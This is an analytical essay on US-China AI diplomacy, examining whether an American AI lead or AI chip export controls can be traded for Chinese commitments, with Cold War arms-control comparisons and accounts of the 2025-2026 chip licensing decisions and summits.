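The early Cold War offers little support for that bet. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. McGuire himself writes that nuclear negotiations with Moscow achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that a hotline and a partial test ban followed within a year. The United States had been ahead in nuclear weapons throughout. On his account, a shared fright brought about the first agreements, yet he rejects the option of waiting for a similar shock.

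AI may differ from nuclear weapons in a way that helps his case. A country with a few dozen nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands, because even a small strike would be catastrophic. Nobody knows whether a country with second-rate AI would have a comparable deterrent. If not, falling two years behind might frighten Beijing more than American nuclear superiority frightened Moscow. But a frightened government might respond with sabotage or a crash programme instead of a treaty.

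China's conduct fits neither prediction neatly. It published a global action plan for AI in July 2025, and a year later launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. Dodge and Hochberg see such moves as an attempt to write rules that would slow the United States. But they describe the 2025 proposals as cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, none of which would limit Chinese models. Roytburg reports that looser controls on AI chips were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators broadly agreed in July 2026 that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the pressure would reduce Washington's leverage over time.

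### Why an AI lead is hard to trade

The United States could trade the Pershing II because inspectors could count the missiles, crews could destroy them, and they had no other use. None of this is true of a lead in AI. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing email, and an inspector would see no change in the model. Dodge and Hochberg make this point in a section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote.

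Civilian uses also make AI harder to bargain away, because a limit on the most capable models would restrict products that American companies sell and that other businesses depend on. Defenders of the MX had to build a coalition for it, and lock-in grew as they succeeded, but AI already has powerful supporters, many of whom have no interest in arms control. In terms of the earlier example, *v*, the value of keeping the thing, starts high, and China would have to offer an unusually large concession to exceed it.

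The leader also cannot give up what it has learned. A company could delete a model, but its staff would still know how they had trained it, and a secret copy would be easy to hide. The United States could promise to stop at some level of capability or to use its models only in certain ways, but it could not undo the progress it had already made. If it shared its methods to induce China to agree and China then cheated, it could not take them back.

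MIRVs posed a similar problem. The SALT II treaty of 1979 got round it by counting every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them. The equivalent for AI is to count hardware. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of AI chips, which only a few companies can make and which sit in large data centres that use a lot of electricity.

Counting AI chips would show how much computing power a country had, but not how the country used it. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes a way to check. AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the owner would keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and test whether the saved records matched the log. They would also need to track chips from the factory, so that a government could not secretly stockpile them.

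Enforcement of existing American rules suggests how hard the tracking would be. Dodge and Hochberg describe a case in which Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia AI chips. They also cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted AI chips through cloud services. Monitoring would also have to cover the AI chips China makes for itself, which would require Beijing to let inspectors in. And a limit on hardware would have to tighten over time, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less hardware.

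Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but they also want strict controls on hardware, cloud access and AI chips already in circulation. Those controls would need much of the same tracking as a treaty but not China's consent, which is presumably why Dodge and Hochberg prefer them.

### What the talks have produced

Washington and Beijing first held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. According to McGuire, who worked on AI and China in the US administration at the time, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. This is one participant's account, but it suggests that Beijing wanted relief from the controls, which gave Washington something to bargain with, even though it was not offering a trade.

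Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. CNAS says this took "a year of grinding diplomacy". Neither Stokes and Remler nor McGuire mentions a concession by either leader in return. The leaders probably didn't need one, because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement shows that the two governments can reach an agreement on AI without a bargaining chip when they have to give up almost nothing.

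The United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The dialogue opened in New York that September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control.

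After the September summit, the White House announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each country would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

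On 16 November the US government tightened its restrictions on AI chips again, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. This was fairly close to the mix of pressure and talks McGuire had recommended, although the US still licensed sales of some AI chips to China. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition".

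According to AsiaOne, Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed, more specifically, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". That would go well beyond the 2024 statement and would count against McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a special case. But it rests on Bessent's account, and "major" could mean almost anything. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A promise this vague is easy to make whether the lead is eight months or twenty-four. Trump and Xi will have another chance to define it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

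The UN's talks on autonomous weapons involve many more countries. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, meeting in Geneva, agreed to develop rules within two years for weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the final text left undecided whether the rules would be binding.

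Those three are major arms producers, so they have the most to trade, but they resisted binding rules instead of saying what they would accept in exchange for them. Many of the countries pressing for a ban have no comparable weapons to offer. The convention also works by consensus among its 128 parties, so Russia could block a deal that the United States and China had agreed on. Some observers and former military officials have suggested that governments consider negotiating outside it.

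## Trading AI chip export controls with China

The United States can offer China relief from its chip export controls, which China has repeatedly asked for. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and officials have presumed they would refuse most applications. So far, a president has been able to lift such controls without a vote in Congress. Since 2025 the Trump administration has lifted some export controls and tightened others during trade talks.

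### Three views of what the controls are for

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, told The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Weeks before the administration imposed them, he had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. If the controls protect a military advantage, it makes little sense to trade them for commercial concessions such as soybean purchases.

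Many in Congress agree. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called export controls "a frontline defense in protecting our national security" (Axios, 2025). Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, wrote to the Trump administration in a letter that Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) released with the words "should not be bargaining chips" in the headline. They cited the law that allows controls on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential. But the passage they quoted also allows controls that "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States", and a president could say that bargaining does that.

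Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has treated the controls as one item among many in the talks with Beijing. When the administration agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, he said lifting the restriction was "all part of a mosaic" in those talks, according to ASPI Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025). Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, gave The Wire China the best argument for this view. He called the military justification "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", because the Chinese military would get the computing power it needed with or without the H20. If the controls serve economic competition, as he thinks, it is reasonable to trade them for economic goods such as Chinese rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, which American manufacturers urgently needed.

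Others have wanted to trade access to AI chips for commitments on AI itself. Winter-Levy (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Export Dilemma*, calls the general approach a "strategy of leverage". Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed requiring countries that want American AI chips to meet safety and security conditions. These might include reporting AI incidents, protecting advanced models from theft and keeping a register of AI chips. O'Keefe wanted the conditions to be "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI".

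Winter-Levy was writing about countries such as the United Arab Emirates, not China. Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42 reportedly came with security protocols, and G42 had reportedly already sold its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment. The Emirates badly wanted the AI chips, and Washington did not want to hold the country back. If Washington sold chips to China, it would be supplying the country that the controls are meant to slow down.

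Officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council nevertheless had a "second agenda: arms control" when they restricted AI chips, The Japan Times reported in 2023. They hoped that a shortage would slow China's work on AI weapons and give governments time to agree on rules for military AI. That is a reason to keep the controls while negotiations continue, not a reason to offer to lift them in return for the rules.

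### What Washington gave and what it received

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within earlier American limits on sales to China, but the Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), Moolenaar said the H20 was still significantly better than anything Chinese companies were mass-producing.

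The first clear trade of export controls involved goods other than AI chips. At talks in Geneva in May 2025, China promised to resume rare earth exports to American companies, and US officials soon accused it of breaking the promise. Washington responded with new curbs on chip design software, jet engine parts, chemicals and nuclear materials. After the two governments met in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the curbs by saying that if China wanted to annoy the United States, the United States was "strong enough to annoy you back equally". TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports that the main controls on AI chips were not up for negotiation in London. China agreed to resume some rare earth sales, and by early July the Commerce Department had lifted the curbs on software.

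This episode is the best case for using an export control as a bargaining chip. The software curbs lasted about five weeks, and China shifted its position. But the United States had to impose new restrictions to obtain something China had already promised, and both governments ended up roughly where they had started, as in Hayes's model of matching bargaining chips. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official now at CNAS, warned that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing.

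Within about a month of the London talks, Nvidia said it would soon have licences to sell the H20 again. Bessent's remark about a mosaic suggests that the decision helped the talks, but neither government published what, if anything, China gave in return. In August the White House confirmed that it would take 15% of the revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. The American companies were to pay this, so it was not a Chinese concession. Moolenaar objected that the arrangement would give the government an incentive to approve sales. Nvidia's finance chief said that month that some licences allowed the company to ship without paying, because officials had not yet made the arrangement a formal rule.

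Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a broader deal, a truce that took effect in November 2025. China suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for Biden's tighter chip controls. It also paused further controls on rare earths. The United States cut tariffs and suspended for a year a new rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Washington again gave up a recent restriction to have a Chinese one removed.

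Soon after Busan, the White House endorsed selling China the H200, a more powerful AI chip than the H20. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* argues that Xi now knew American security controls were "up for negotiation, if the price is right". In January 2026 the administration began judging licence applications for the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It announced no Chinese concession in return.

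There was no obvious one at the Beijing summit in May either. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the two governments "did not talk about chip export controls", yet Washington cleared H200 sales to several Chinese companies shortly afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Greer called buying them a "sovereign decision" for China. Chinese customs then blocked the chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that about ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but that very few had arrived by July.

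When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments extended their truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. American officials still complained that China was delivering fewer rare earths than promised, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting a large loophole, which let Chinese companies rent restricted AI chips in data centres abroad when they could not buy them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion to China. The rule took effect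 on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

That timing may have been a bargaining tactic. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders. There were also domestic reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting AI chips to China. Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections, and critics in Congress were demanding tougher enforcement. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology.

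China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November it agreed to keep its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended until 10 January, when the rest of the truce expires. A researcher at the ministry said China was showing "some patience" and still had "many options". So the United States tightened its controls and kept its access to the minerals, at least for a few weeks, though Chinese officials may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

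None of these exchanges brought the United States a Chinese commitment on AI safety or arms control. The closest candidate is the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026, but neither has publicly linked it to an export control. The controls may have provided the time officials wanted in 2022, but Washington and Beijing have so far used that time to agree only on a statement about nuclear weapons and some vague pledges.

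One reason may be that commercial goods are easier to trade than promises about AI safety. If China stops delivering magnets, American manufacturers notice within weeks, and the US government can stop licensing AI chip exports. A promise to train AI models safely has no delivery date and is much harder to check.

### Why a control is not like a missile

When the United States destroyed its Pershing IIs, the Soviet Union became safer but gained no weapons. Lifting an export control gives the rival the goods the control was keeping from it.

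How much a trade would give China depends on technical details. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow sales of a version of Nvidia's B300 with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Heim told The Wire China that even at half strength the B300 would outperform the H100, one of the AI chips that the 2022 controls were meant to keep from China. Saif Khan, who helped design those controls, pointed out that Chinese companies could make up for the lower performance by buying more chips. He said unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

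Washington also can't take back AI chips it has already sold. It can reimpose the controls, which limits the damage from a bad deal but makes its offers less attractive, because China can't count on them lasting. A Soviet leader in 1987, by contrast, could be fairly confident that the United States wouldn't rebuild its missiles within a few months. Just Security argues that the repeated policy changes on the H20 gave Chinese customers every reason to turn to Huawei, whose supplies don't depend on the next deal between Trump and Xi.

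Exporters lose sales for as long as an export control lasts. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although the company's sales there nearly tripled. The benefit to the United States shrinks as China learns to make better AI chips. So *v*, the value the owner gets from keeping the bargaining chip, tends to fall over time for an export control, while it tends to rise for a weapon under construction.

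The controls also depend on allies. Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that China needs to produce advanced chips, and their governments reluctantly gave up sales to support the American policy. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo summed up Japan's position as "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict" with Washington. American officials argued that the controls were for security. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under Biden, said that China had long accused the United States of using controls for economic leverage and that American officials had always denied it. That denial was harder to believe after the London talks, and the Dutch and Japanese governments might reasonably ask why their companies should lose business to help Washington get a better deal on magnets.

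Like the export controls, the missiles in Europe depended on allies, but West Germany and the others knew from the start that NATO was offering to trade them. Under the dual-track strategy, that offer helped justify the deployment. Washington presented its export controls to allies as non-negotiable, so trading them does more harm to the coalition than trading the missiles did.

### Should the United States sell before the price falls?

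If the controls are losing value, that is a reason to trade them early. Winter-Levy describes this as bargaining "before U.S. leverage wastes away as Chinese chip production ramps up". An export licence that China would make concessions for today may be worth little once Huawei can supply equivalent chips.

But the controls also benefit the United States most while China is furthest behind. Suppose keeping them is worth 10 to the United States today, and China would offer a concession worth 8. If better Chinese AI chips halve both values in two years, to 5 and 4, the United States should refuse the trade both now and then. If China's offer were worth 12 today, trading now would gain 2, while waiting two years would reduce the gain to 1. The prospect of a smaller offer later is therefore a reason to hurry only if the trade is already worth making.

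The figures on Chinese production suggest that the decline has been slow. Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The H200 licences would allow ten companies to buy 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in total. That is nearly four times as many, before counting any difference in quality. McGuire's estimate of Chinese output for 2026 is also low. These are American estimates, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, thought Biden's officials had underestimated what China could make for export. Even so, China would have to expand production enormously before American AI chips stopped mattering to it.

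However, Beijing could have bought several times as many AI chips as China makes in a year, and Chinese customs officers turned them away. Beijing may have decided that building up Huawei was worth a few years of scarcity. If so, permission to buy the H200 was a poor bargaining chip from the start, however much Chinese companies wanted it.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would also get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres overseas, and another 7% from smuggled AI chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives these estimates and says both routes are now under scrutiny. For the next year or two, American leverage may therefore depend more on enforcement than on what Chinese factories can produce. If the November rule works, Chinese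 companies will lose much of that rented computing power, and a licence will be worth more than it was in May. Closing loopholes can restore an export control's bargaining value in a way that isn't possible for an obsolete weapon.

In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed a plan that would avoid bargaining altogether. As set out in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), the United States would sell China only AI chips slightly better than those China could make at scale, and would aim to hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of the American total. The limit on chip quality would rise automatically as China's own chips improved, with no concession in return. This would give up any bargaining value the older controls still had, but it would give Chinese companies a reason to keep buying American chips, though the Chinese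 government's treatment of the H200 suggests it might not let them.

### Giving a control away too cheaply

The main danger with Cold War bargaining chips was that they would become permanent, because contractors and officers wanted to keep the weapons. Export controls are more likely to be lifted for too little in return, because Nvidia, the biggest company involved, loses money while they last and wants them gone. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his case to Trump in person.

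The United States seems to have eased its chip controls at least once without getting anything in return, when it cleared the H200 without announcing any Chinese concession. It also gave ground by delaying. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on global sales of AI chips, but did so only in November 2026. In the meantime, according to The Korea Times, restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported Trump's suggestion that Lutnick might have delayed the new restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, China got a valuable concession without having to ask for it, though Washington got some calm in return.

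Officials also need to know how much an H20 or a degraded B300 would help China, or they can't judge whether China's offer is good enough. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had lost at least 30% of the staff working on policy and licences by September 2025, according to The Wire China.

Congress could still lock the controls in. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and senators have proposed that Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. A president who needed Congress's approval could credibly hold out for more, as Nixon did when Safeguard survived in the Senate. But some of the members who want that power think the controls should never be traded away, so if Beijing offered a serious commitment on AI, Washington might no longer be able to accept it.
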